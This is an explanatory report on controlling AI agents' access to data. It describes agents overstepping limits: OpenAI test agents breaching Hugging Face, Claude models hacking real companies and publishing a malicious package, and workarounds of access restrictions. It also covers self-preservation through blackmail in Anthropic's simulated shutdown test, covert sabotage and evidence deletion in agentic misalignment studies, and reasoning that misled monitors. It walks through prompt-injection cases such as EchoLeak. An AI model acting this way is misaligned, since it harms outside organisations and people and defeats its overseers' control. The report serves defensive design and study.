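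OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It had software that checks a model's reasoning (the text a model writes while working through a task) for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the software using lessons from the incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and the alert on 27 June did not lead to action.

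Some agents read the message board and refused to join the others, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking". An agent that behaves well in one run may therefore behave badly in the next, even with the same access.

### Claude models that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review records of its own cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Each model had been asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, had left the models with internet access.

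In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

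In the most extreme case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review, but the earliest dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed either. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. As with Twitter's logs, the evidence was already in the records, but nobody had looked for it.

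At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and they attacked what they found. In September the company withdrew much of that defence. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also faults the models for "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets them carry on, and "recklessness", which means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

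The evidence comes partly from rerunning the incidents. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its recorded run and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the hints were replaced by unambiguous evidence. Opus 4.7 responded better, and went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

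Biased reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The software missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly and persuasively claimed that it was in a simulation. NSA analysts had given similarly plausible reasons for spying on their partners, though they presumably knew those reasons were false.

Anthropic still believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents, and it is probably right. But a separate case shows that misconfiguration is not the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people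 and organisations.

Newer models do better but are still not reliable. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do in a real one.

All these models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In October, though, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases from the company's tests and its staff's use of Claude. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also used link-shortening services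 to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones. But they resemble the misuse of a data tool more closely than the break-ins do, because the model hit an access limit and got around it.

### Instructions planted in an agent's reading

Outsiders can also exploit an agent that is doing what its user asked. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents for its staff. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it might read that email alongside the company's files, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee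 clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

An ordinary permission check would not stop this prompt injection, because Copilot looked up only files that the employee it was working for was entitled to read. The log would show a legitimate user and assistant.

Something similar happened among OpenAI's agents, without an outside attacker. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead without checking, although the other agent had no authority to approve anything. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

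### Blackmail at a fictional company

None of these agents used what it had read against a particular person. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether a model might do that. It gave models access to a simulated company's internal emails. In one run, Claude Opus 4 learned from the emails that the company was likely to shut it down and that an executive was having an affair, then threatened to reveal the affair.

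The Jerusalem Post reports that models committed blackmail or other insider misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested. They were most likely to do so when they faced replacement or their goals conflicted. Other developers' models behaved similarly, often disobeying explicit instructions.

The model could find the secret within its permissions because reading the emails was part of its job. Its access would have looked normal in a log, much as Abouammo's searches at Twitter could pass for a media manager's work. Narrower access could have helped only by keeping the executive's private messages from a model that did not need them.

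The set-up was artificial. The researchers put a threat to the model, a damaging secret and the means to exploit it in one place, a combination few real inboxes would contain. The 96% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail anyone in a real office. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. But the experiment showed that some models would use private information as leverage when the situation favoured it.

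Anthropic later traced the blackmail behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and said it had eliminated the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A follow-up study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but different failures in new scenarios.

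In one test, an agent worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading notice, then deleted the record of the payment when Marcus asked it to tidy the file. In another, the same model discovered the fraud, passed facts from Marcus's files to a lawyer and warned investors, even though he had told it to stop. A company could not safely let an agent decide for itself when to leak confidential files, even though many people would have more sympathy for the second agent than for the one that obeyed a dishonest user.

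In another scenario, an AI research agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, although many interfered openly. In 12 of its runs, Gemini's reasoning also mentioned that the situation might be a test.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these results, because they were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. They also cite a real case of attempted coercion. An agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, to make him change his mind after he rejected its code.

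### Causes of the agent incidents, and human motives

Most of the incidents fall under error, manipulation by an outsider, or pursuit of a task past its limits.

| Incident | Access involved | How it came to light | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Power to delete a live database | The user reported the loss | Error |
| PocketOS | Token with full powers at the hosting company | The data disappeared | Error |
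| Amazon | Misconfigured role | A service failed | Error |
| Meta | Ability to post on an internal forum | Staff could see restricted data | Error |
| EchoLeak | An employee's emails and documents | Security researchers found the flaw | Outside manipulation |
| OpenAI | Shared credentials, then exposed and stolen ones | Alert eight days after the Hugging Face intrusion began | Task pursued past its limits |
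| Claude tests with the internet left on by mistake | Open connection, then weak or stolen credentials | Review up to seven months later | Task pursued past its limits |

The boundary between error and overreach is blurred. Replit's agent ignored an explicit instruction, and if the Financial Times' source is right, Kiro deleted the environment because it judged this the best way to do its job. The distinction still matters because an agent that makes a mistake may stop at the first refusal, while one that keeps pursuing its task may try to get around it.

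An agent's errors resemble human carelessness, such as the typing mistakes in FBI searches, but an agent can do far more damage before anyone notices. Unlike an employee who takes a bribe, a manipulated agent gains nothing and may not detect that someone is using it.

Staff misuse is a weaker parallel for agents that pursue a task too far. The closest cases are the NSA analysts who skipped required checks to save time and the ByteDance investigators who tracked journalists to find a leak. An employee who cannot complete a spreadsheet normally tells someone. Few would break into another company to pass a test, and most would worry about losing their job or going to prison. The Claude models in the four incidents kept working for between 10 and 34 hours per run.

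No agent in the real incidents looked up a former partner or a celebrity out of curiosity. The blackmail experiment comes closest to a personal motive, since the model appeared to be protecting itself, but it was a simulation. Personal motives are more likely to come from the agent's user, as in the case of Marcus and his $35,000.

Published incidents probably also underrepresent agents that read more data than they need. A deleted database or a failed service is hard to miss. But if an agent reads 500 customers' records to answer a question about one, everything keeps working and the customer gets the right answer. Anthropic had to search its records deliberately to find models breaking into real companies, and unnecessary reading would be much harder to spot.

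## Limiting what an AI agent can reach

At Replit and PocketOS, AI agents deleted live databases because their permissions went far beyond the task. An organisation can prevent much of this damage by deciding, before an agent starts work, which records and actions its credentials will cover. Telling the agent to stay within its task is easier but, in tests, much less reliable.

### One refund under three kinds of credentials

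Suppose a support worker at an online shop asks an agent to refund order 4821, a $35 lamp that arrived broken. The agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues the refund. Its look-up tool can open any customer's record. The agent might confuse the order number with another, or the complaint might contain a planted instruction to collect other customers' records and email them to an outside address.

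Under delegated access, the agent could open every record the worker can, but the shop can choose to pass on only some of the worker's permissions. OAuth, one of the standards Booth and colleagues are considering for agents, uses access tokens that can cover just part of what the user may do.

When an agent uses a service account, the worker's own access limits no longer apply. A worker who may see only European customers' records could get American customers' records by asking the agent for them. If several agents share the account, one stolen password exposes everything that any of them can reach, as Uber's shared key did.

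The shop could instead issue a short-lived access token for this refund alone. When the worker starts the refund, a separate program confirms that the case is open and creates the token, which names the agent, the worker, the order and the permitted actions. The database checks the token at every request, and the token expires after a few minutes, so it cannot become leftover access like that used by a Twitter engineer to spy on dissidents.

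| Credential | If the agent enters the wrong order number | If the agent obeys the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated access, with all the worker's permissions | It can refund any order that the worker could | It can open every record that the worker could |
| Service account | It can refund any order the account covers | It can open every record the account covers, including ones closed to the worker |
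| Token for order 4821 | The database refuses | The database refuses, but the agent could still leak this customer's details |

A short lifetime gives little protection if the token covers too much. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, so a ten-minute token for all customer records would leave ample time to copy many of them. The program that issues tokens also has to work out the scope from the case itself rather than from the agent's description of what the task needs, because a planted instruction can make the agent ask for more.

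### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority for a person who lacks it. An attacker who plants an instruction for an AI agent has no right to see other customers' records, but the agent does, so an ordinary permission check lets the request through, as with the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other security agencies co-wrote, describes an agent that installs software updates and can change files on every company device. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the employee had no permission to delete them.

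Delegated access would prevent this, because the agent would have only that employee's permissions. It would not stop the planted instruction in the complaint, because the support worker the agent acts for is allowed to open other customers' records. To stop that, the shop has to restrict the agent to one order or prevent the complaint's text from influencing which records the agent opens.

The timing of permission checks also matters. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that handles support tickets checks its permissions once, at start-up, and then reuses the answer. An attacker who takes over a scheduling add-on can therefore reach sensitive account functions, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. The remedy is to check each access at the point of use. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace and control what agents do, cites a 1975 paper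 for this principle.

### Written rules and enforced ones

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to list the tools it may use in its instructions and forbid the rest. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested this on three models. With no restriction, the rate of unauthorised tool calls ranged from 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools and banning all others still left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked.

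The same study then tested a proxy, a program that relays requests between the models and their tools. The proxy showed each agent only the tools it was authorised to use and checked its authorisation again on each call. Unauthorised calls fell to zero. The design almost guarantees that result, since an agent cannot use a tool if the proxy refuses to relay the call. The 37% is more informative, because many companies rely on written instructions alone.

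Hiding tools would not solve the shop's problem, though. The refund agent needs the look-up tool, and that one tool opens every record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of such controls, therefore applies least privilege at five levels:

| Level | Possible limit for the refund |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | Order look-up and refunds, but no bulk export |
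| Tools it can use at this step | No refund until it has read the order |
| Details of each call | Order 4821 only, and no more than $35 |
| Data that comes back | The order and payment reference, without the home address |
| Work passed to other agents | The agent that drafts the reply cannot issue refunds |

The third level matters most for internal data tools, because a permission to "look up customers" covers both the customer who complained and a worker's former partner. Only the details of the tool call distinguish the two lookups.

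### Progent's rules on each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe software that checks those details. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. For the refund, the first policy might contain two:

- Allow the order look-up if the order number is 4821.
- Allow a refund if the order number is 4821.

Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows, much as the FBI's search systems came to exclude intercepted messages unless an employee chose to include them. By default, it gives the agent the reason for the refusal so the agent can try another way to finish the task. A rule can instead stop the agent or ask the user to decide. The check doesn't use an AI model, so persuasive text cannot change its result.

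A model does write the rules. At the start it sees only the user's request and the list of tools, neither of which an outsider is supposed to control. As the agent works, the model proposes updates, and these are riskier because they draw on material the agent has read. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

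*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent treats a policy update as an expansion, which needs approval, if the new policy allows any call that the old one would have blocked. It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that meets the new policy's conditions but not the old one's.

In the refund example, the agent reads order 4821, which shows that the lamp cost $35. The model proposes to cap the refund at $35, and Progent applies the change at once because it only removes permissions. If the model next proposes access to the buyer's customer record, Progent requires approval because the change adds permissions. A planted instruction might lead the model to propose access to every customer's record, but that change would also require approval.

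Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, and far fewer attacks succeeded:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
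| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools.

Only 6% of policy updates in AgentDojo were expansions, so a careful approver would have few to review. The first policy was also mostly sufficient, which suggests that software can often predict what a task will need from the request alone. But many of the test tasks had clear goals, and real requests may be vaguer.

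The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and Progent cut this to 0.5%. Progent therefore prevents fewer additional attacks when the model already resists planted instructions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong. It also warns that policy updates based on malicious text could loosen the restrictions. The solver's check addresses the second problem only if the approver sometimes refuses.

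Progent assumes that the user is honest, which limits what it can do about the misuse of data tools. If a support worker asks the agent to find an ex-partner's address, the model will write a policy that allows exactly that search. The organisation can add fixed rules that override the model's, such as a ban on exporting customer data, but somebody has to think of them in advance. The AgentDojo tests let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore doesn't show how often an agent under Progent reads more than it needs.

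### CaMeL's separation of plans and data

CaMeL, another design from 2025, prevents material the agent reads from changing its plan. It turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the refund, the plan might be to fetch order 4821, check that it qualifies and return the money. The complaint could supply a detail, such as the reason for the refund, but not add a step that opens other customers' records.

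CaMeL also tracks where data came from and checks this before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that an agent confined to an isolated environment but allowed to send email can still be led by a planted instruction to put sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL could let the shop's agent write to the address in the customer's record but not to one that appeared only in the complaint.

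This protects against the confused deputy problem better than checking the agent's identity does, because it takes account of whose text is influencing the call. However, Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the inside of an agent and makes the agent less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

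Some tasks also can't be planned until the agent has read something. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to a work chat, which nobody could have predicted from the request. An agent limited to a fixed plan would have to stop there. Progent would request approval to use the extra tools, which keeps the agent useful but depends on the approver's judgement.

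Newer systems combine these approaches. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes Agent-Sentry, which checks where each detail of a tool call came from and whether the call fits the user's intent and the agent's usual behaviour. There is no agreed test for comparing the designs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should report how often a control blocks or delays legitimate work or bothers the user, as well as how many attacks it stops.

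### Do agents take more data than they need?

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested whether agents practise data minimisation, which means using sensitive information only when the task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude carried out realistic tasks on simulated websites. They were prone to using sensitive information they did not need, even though no one had tricked them into it. Adding a privacy instruction reduced these leaks. The study also found that watching agents do whole tasks was a more realistic test than asking models questions about privacy.

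Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *GapLeak* (November 2026) examines what agents do when they lack information they need. They tended to look for it in sources they were not authorised to use. Misleading guidance on a website could then lead them to disclose what they had gathered. Telling agents to follow least privilege only partly reduced these disclosures, and the agents completed fewer tasks as a result.

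*GapLeak* attributes this to a difference between what an agent is allowed to use and what it can reach. An instruction changes only what the agent is allowed to use. It may make matters worse in one respect, because the agent is left short of information while it can still reach the forbidden source. AirGapAgent, an earlier design, uses a second model to pass on only the data that the task requires. That should help with the refund if the agent can get customer records only through the second model, but not if it can also query the database directly.

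Agents can also take more power than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that choose a highly privileged tool when a more limited one would do. It proposes training them to put up with temporary failures and to use greater privileges only as a last resort. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but a safety check stopped it.

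These tests mostly measure what agents use or disclose, so they may miss records that an agent opens and never mentions. An employee who reads a neighbour's medical file commits a violation even if he never uses or discloses what he read. An agent that opens a patient's file by mistake and ignores it may not harm her, but the contents stay in the material the agent is working from, and a later mistake or planted instruction could lead the agent to disclose them.

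### Approval prompts that users stop reading

Many agents ask a person for permission before they act. This form of pre-approval works only if people read the requests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they evidently pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

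In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and real users also take shortcuts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Nearly all of those users had rules so broad that Claude could run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

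Anthropic has since replaced most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier, a separate AI model, checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team subscribers in August, and in October Anthropic announced plans to extend it to most Claude apps.

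The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It caught 800 that the testers approved and missed only six that they caught. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research built attacks to get past the classifier. Anthropic improved it in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have used the two modes for different work.

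In another test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

The evidence that people miss dangerous commands is stronger than the evidence that auto mode is safe. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands lets through about one in nine, whereas an access token limited to order 4821 blocks access to every other order. Auto mode is also designed mainly for coding, and a check for destructive actions could easily let an agent open a stranger's customer record, since this destroys nothing and may send nothing outside the company. Anthropic has added rules about who may see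 and share confidential data, but its published tests do not measure unnecessary look-ups.

Human approval can still work if it is rare. Progent needed it for only 6% of policy updates, and human review reduced successful attacks to zero. An approver who sees one request to widen the agent's access, along with the reason for it, makes a decision more like an FBI lawyer's than a programmer's. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

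### Official guidance in late 2026

The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance that security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out refund agents at any shop whose customer records count as sensitive.

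The rest of the guidance assumes that organisations will give agents some access anyway. Among other things, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that organisations:

- give each agent its own identity and keys, and refuse any agent that is not on a register
- replace permanent passwords with credentials that expire when the job is done
- check authority at every request
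- stop agents from changing their own privileges
- let designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need human approval

The agencies acknowledge that the standards are immature and that rules designed for people do not always suit agents.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk Galluzzo gave in November (Galluzzo, 2026). On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE summarizes the comments and invites more. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) NIST still plans to demonstrate how agents can use existing identity standards, but has not yet published a full description of the project.

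In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see it. This question is particularly relevant to data tools. A worker might have permission to see a customer's orders, delivery times and address separately, but together they could reveal when the customer is away from home, which permission checks on each record would not catch.

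Meanwhile, NIST has published more general material, including guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, finalised in September (NIST, 2026), and a blog post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In an earlier post that draws on the public comments, NIST argues that many of the identity problems with agents have troubled ordinary systems for decades, and warns companies against returning to outdated practices in the rush to adopt agents. None of this work is binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing requirements, especially in finance.

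### Whether narrow access suits agents better than people

Organisations give employees broad access largely because they cannot predict what the employees will need, but an agent often starts with a single written task. A shop can create a new agent for each refund, give it access to one order and shut it down afterwards. Doing the same for employees would mean changing their permissions dozens of times a day.

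Denying access to an agent also does less harm than denying it to an employee. A refund agent can wait or pass the case to a person, whereas a doctor may need a record immediately. Prevention is more valuable with agents because they work so fast that an alert may come too late. The results on written rules also suggest that an organisation can rely less on an agent to comply than on most employees, who fear losing their jobs.

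The argument against tight limits is that people use agents because they can deal with the unexpected. An agent investigating fraud, like a human analyst, may have to follow payments through accounts that nobody could have listed in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that this flexibility tempts developers to give agents many tools and credentials at the start. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. The shortcuts that Claude Code users take suggest that many will disable a control that interrupts them too often.

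Tight limits can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. OpenAI's agents began looking for a way onto the internet because they could not open the files they needed, and the agents in *GapLeak* turned to unauthorised sources for a similar reason. Limits therefore have to hold even when the agent tries to get round them, and the agent needs a way to report that it cannot finish the task.

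Narrow access seems to work better for agents than for people on bounded tasks such as a refund, an appointment or a change of address. Progent's first policies, which were based only on the request and the list of tools, stopped most attacks without a noticeable loss of completed work. The advantage is much smaller for open-ended investigations, because it is unclear at the outset which records will matter. An agent doing this work could start with a few records and request more as it finds leads, with a person approving each request. If it needs hundreds of approvals, that person will probably stop reading the requests.

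Narrow access alone does not stop a dishonest employee. A token that opens only one customer's record offers no protection if the worker can choose any customer and claim to be processing a refund. The program that issues the token must first confirm that the customer has a real order and an open complaint. Support tools at Ring and Uber already needed this check before anyone connected an agent to them.

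## Reasons, logs and alerts when the user is an AI agent

An agent issuing a refund needs only a token limited to that order, but an agent investigating fraud may need records that nobody could list in advance. Where access has to stay broad, organisations rely on written reasons, logs, alerts and sanctions. These controls work on employees partly because people dislike extra effort, have regular habits and fear losing their jobs, but an agent lacks some of these traits.

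### Reasons that cost an agent nothing

Writing a reason takes a person some effort and leaves a statement that an investigator can later use against them. At the FBI, having to write one probably also made employees consider whether a search met the legal standard. An agent can produce a detailed, plausible reason for any look-up in seconds, and it has no career to lose if the reason is false. If the refund agent opened a stranger's order, it might record "checking for duplicate claims", which would look far more legitimate in a log than a police officer's "idk".

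The reason would still be useful if it showed what had led the agent to make the search. Researchers have tested something similar by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model admits to using it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors into a model's written reasoning and checks whether they affect what the model writes next. If they have no effect, the model was not relying on that text. How much the text mattered depended on how difficult the task was.

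*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites work suggesting that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. A model hardly needs to reason to open an order, so the justifications it writes for each query may be less faithful. However, this research mostly concerns answers to questions, and the reasons agents give for database searches could be more or less reliable than it suggests.

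A reason can also be true but incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out important factors. An agent that obeyed a planted instruction could truthfully write that it was handling the complaint about order 4821, without mentioning the instruction.

Asking for a reason before the search may still help. If written reasoning influences what a model does on harder tasks, an agent that has to explain an unusual search may be less likely to run it. The stated reason may also give an investigator a lead. But a permission check should not accept that reason as evidence that the search is proper, since Claude Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation fooled Anthropic's monitoring software.

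### Checking a search against someone else's request

The shop can instead compare each look-up with a record that the agent did not write. When the agent requests order 4821, the database checks that the customer who placed the order has an open complaint about it. If order 4822 has no such complaint, a request for it fails, whatever reason the agent gives. The check should use the order and account numbers and ignore the complaint's text, because an attacker could write there that other customers' orders are relevant. The agent should also be unable to file or edit complaints, since it could otherwise create a complaint to justify a look-up.

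*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) builds on task-based access control, which grants permissions for one task and ends them when the task does. For a task *t*, the permissions form a set of pairs:

Π(*t*) = {(*s*, *x*) : *t* needs operation *x* on resource *s*}

For the refund, the set might contain (order database, read) and (refund tool, execute). To keep the agent out of other customers' orders, the shop has to define the resource as order 4821 instead of the whole database.

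Many tasks have no order number to check an action against, so some systems have another AI model judge whether the action fits the request. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something, and removes tool outputs because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier became worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's request. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

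*AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for coding agents, lets its reviewing model read the agent's rationale. The model decides whether each access is necessary for the user's task and safe to allow, and weighs need against safety in unclear cases. The rationale could help with open-ended work, where the need for a file may become clear only several steps later, but it also gives the agent a chance to argue for access it should not have. *MetaPermit* (2026) has a model infer attributes of a request in a fixed format instead of just answering "permit" or "deny". An auditor should find it easier to challenge one wrong attribute than an unexplained verdict.

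In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A support worker who tells an agent to "sort out this customer's problem" may not want it to read through everything the customer has ever bought.

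Delegation can also make unauthorised requests harder to spot. A sub-agent, which does part of a task for another agent, receives that agent's instructions as if they came from the user. If the refund agent wrongly asks a sub-agent to fetch 500 orders, the sub-agent's work will look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier on both the handover and the sub-agent's actions. The shop could check every query against the original complaint, no matter how many agents the request has passed through.

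In Claude Code, ordinary file reads and searches skip the classifier, so if a company kept customer records in ordinary files, the classifier would not check an agent's access to them. The result of the agent's task might not reveal a problem either. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a task successfully and still exceed the authority its user gave it.

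### Tracing a query back to a person

Twitter's logs were useful to investigators because each entry identified an employee whom the company could question. With agents, one request can set off a series of others. For example, a support worker asks a refund agent to deal with a broken lamp, the refund agent asks a sub-agent to find the order, and the sub-agent queries the database. If the log names only the sub-agent, an auditor cannot tell whose request led to the query.

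*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would record who requested an action, which agent planned it and which one carried it out, along with the tool, the authority and the rules that applied. An entry for the refund might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Person who made the request | The support worker's staff number |
| Task | The complaint about order 4821 |
| Agent that planned the work | This run of the refund agent, with its model version |
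| Agent that made the query | The look-up sub-agent, with a link to the step that called it |
| Authority | A token to read order 4821, and the rules in force at the time |
| Record opened | Order 4821, and which details the database returned |
| Result | The time, and whether the database allowed the query |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a template for logging calls between agents. The template records the identities of both agents, the task, the permissions, the outcome and a link to the step that made the call. It has no field for the person who started the work or for the customer whose record the agent opened. Developers who used it for a customer database would need to add both fields so that someone could search the log for a worker who kept looking up the same person.

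When agents share a service account, even an otherwise complete log doesn't show whose agent made a query, because every query appears under the same name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes calls that carry valid credentials and pass every check but cannot be traced to a responsible person. It calls these more dangerous than calls without valid credentials, because they look legitimate. A worker who had an agent look up a former partner could hide the search among thousands that agents made for colleagues.

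*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a measure called attribution completeness:

Attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain of responsibility / all actions

An organization that could trace 9,900 of 10,000 queries would score 99%. As with the NSA's compliance rate, a high score doesn't rule out serious misuse, because a worker with something to hide would want their searches to be among the 100 that nobody can trace.

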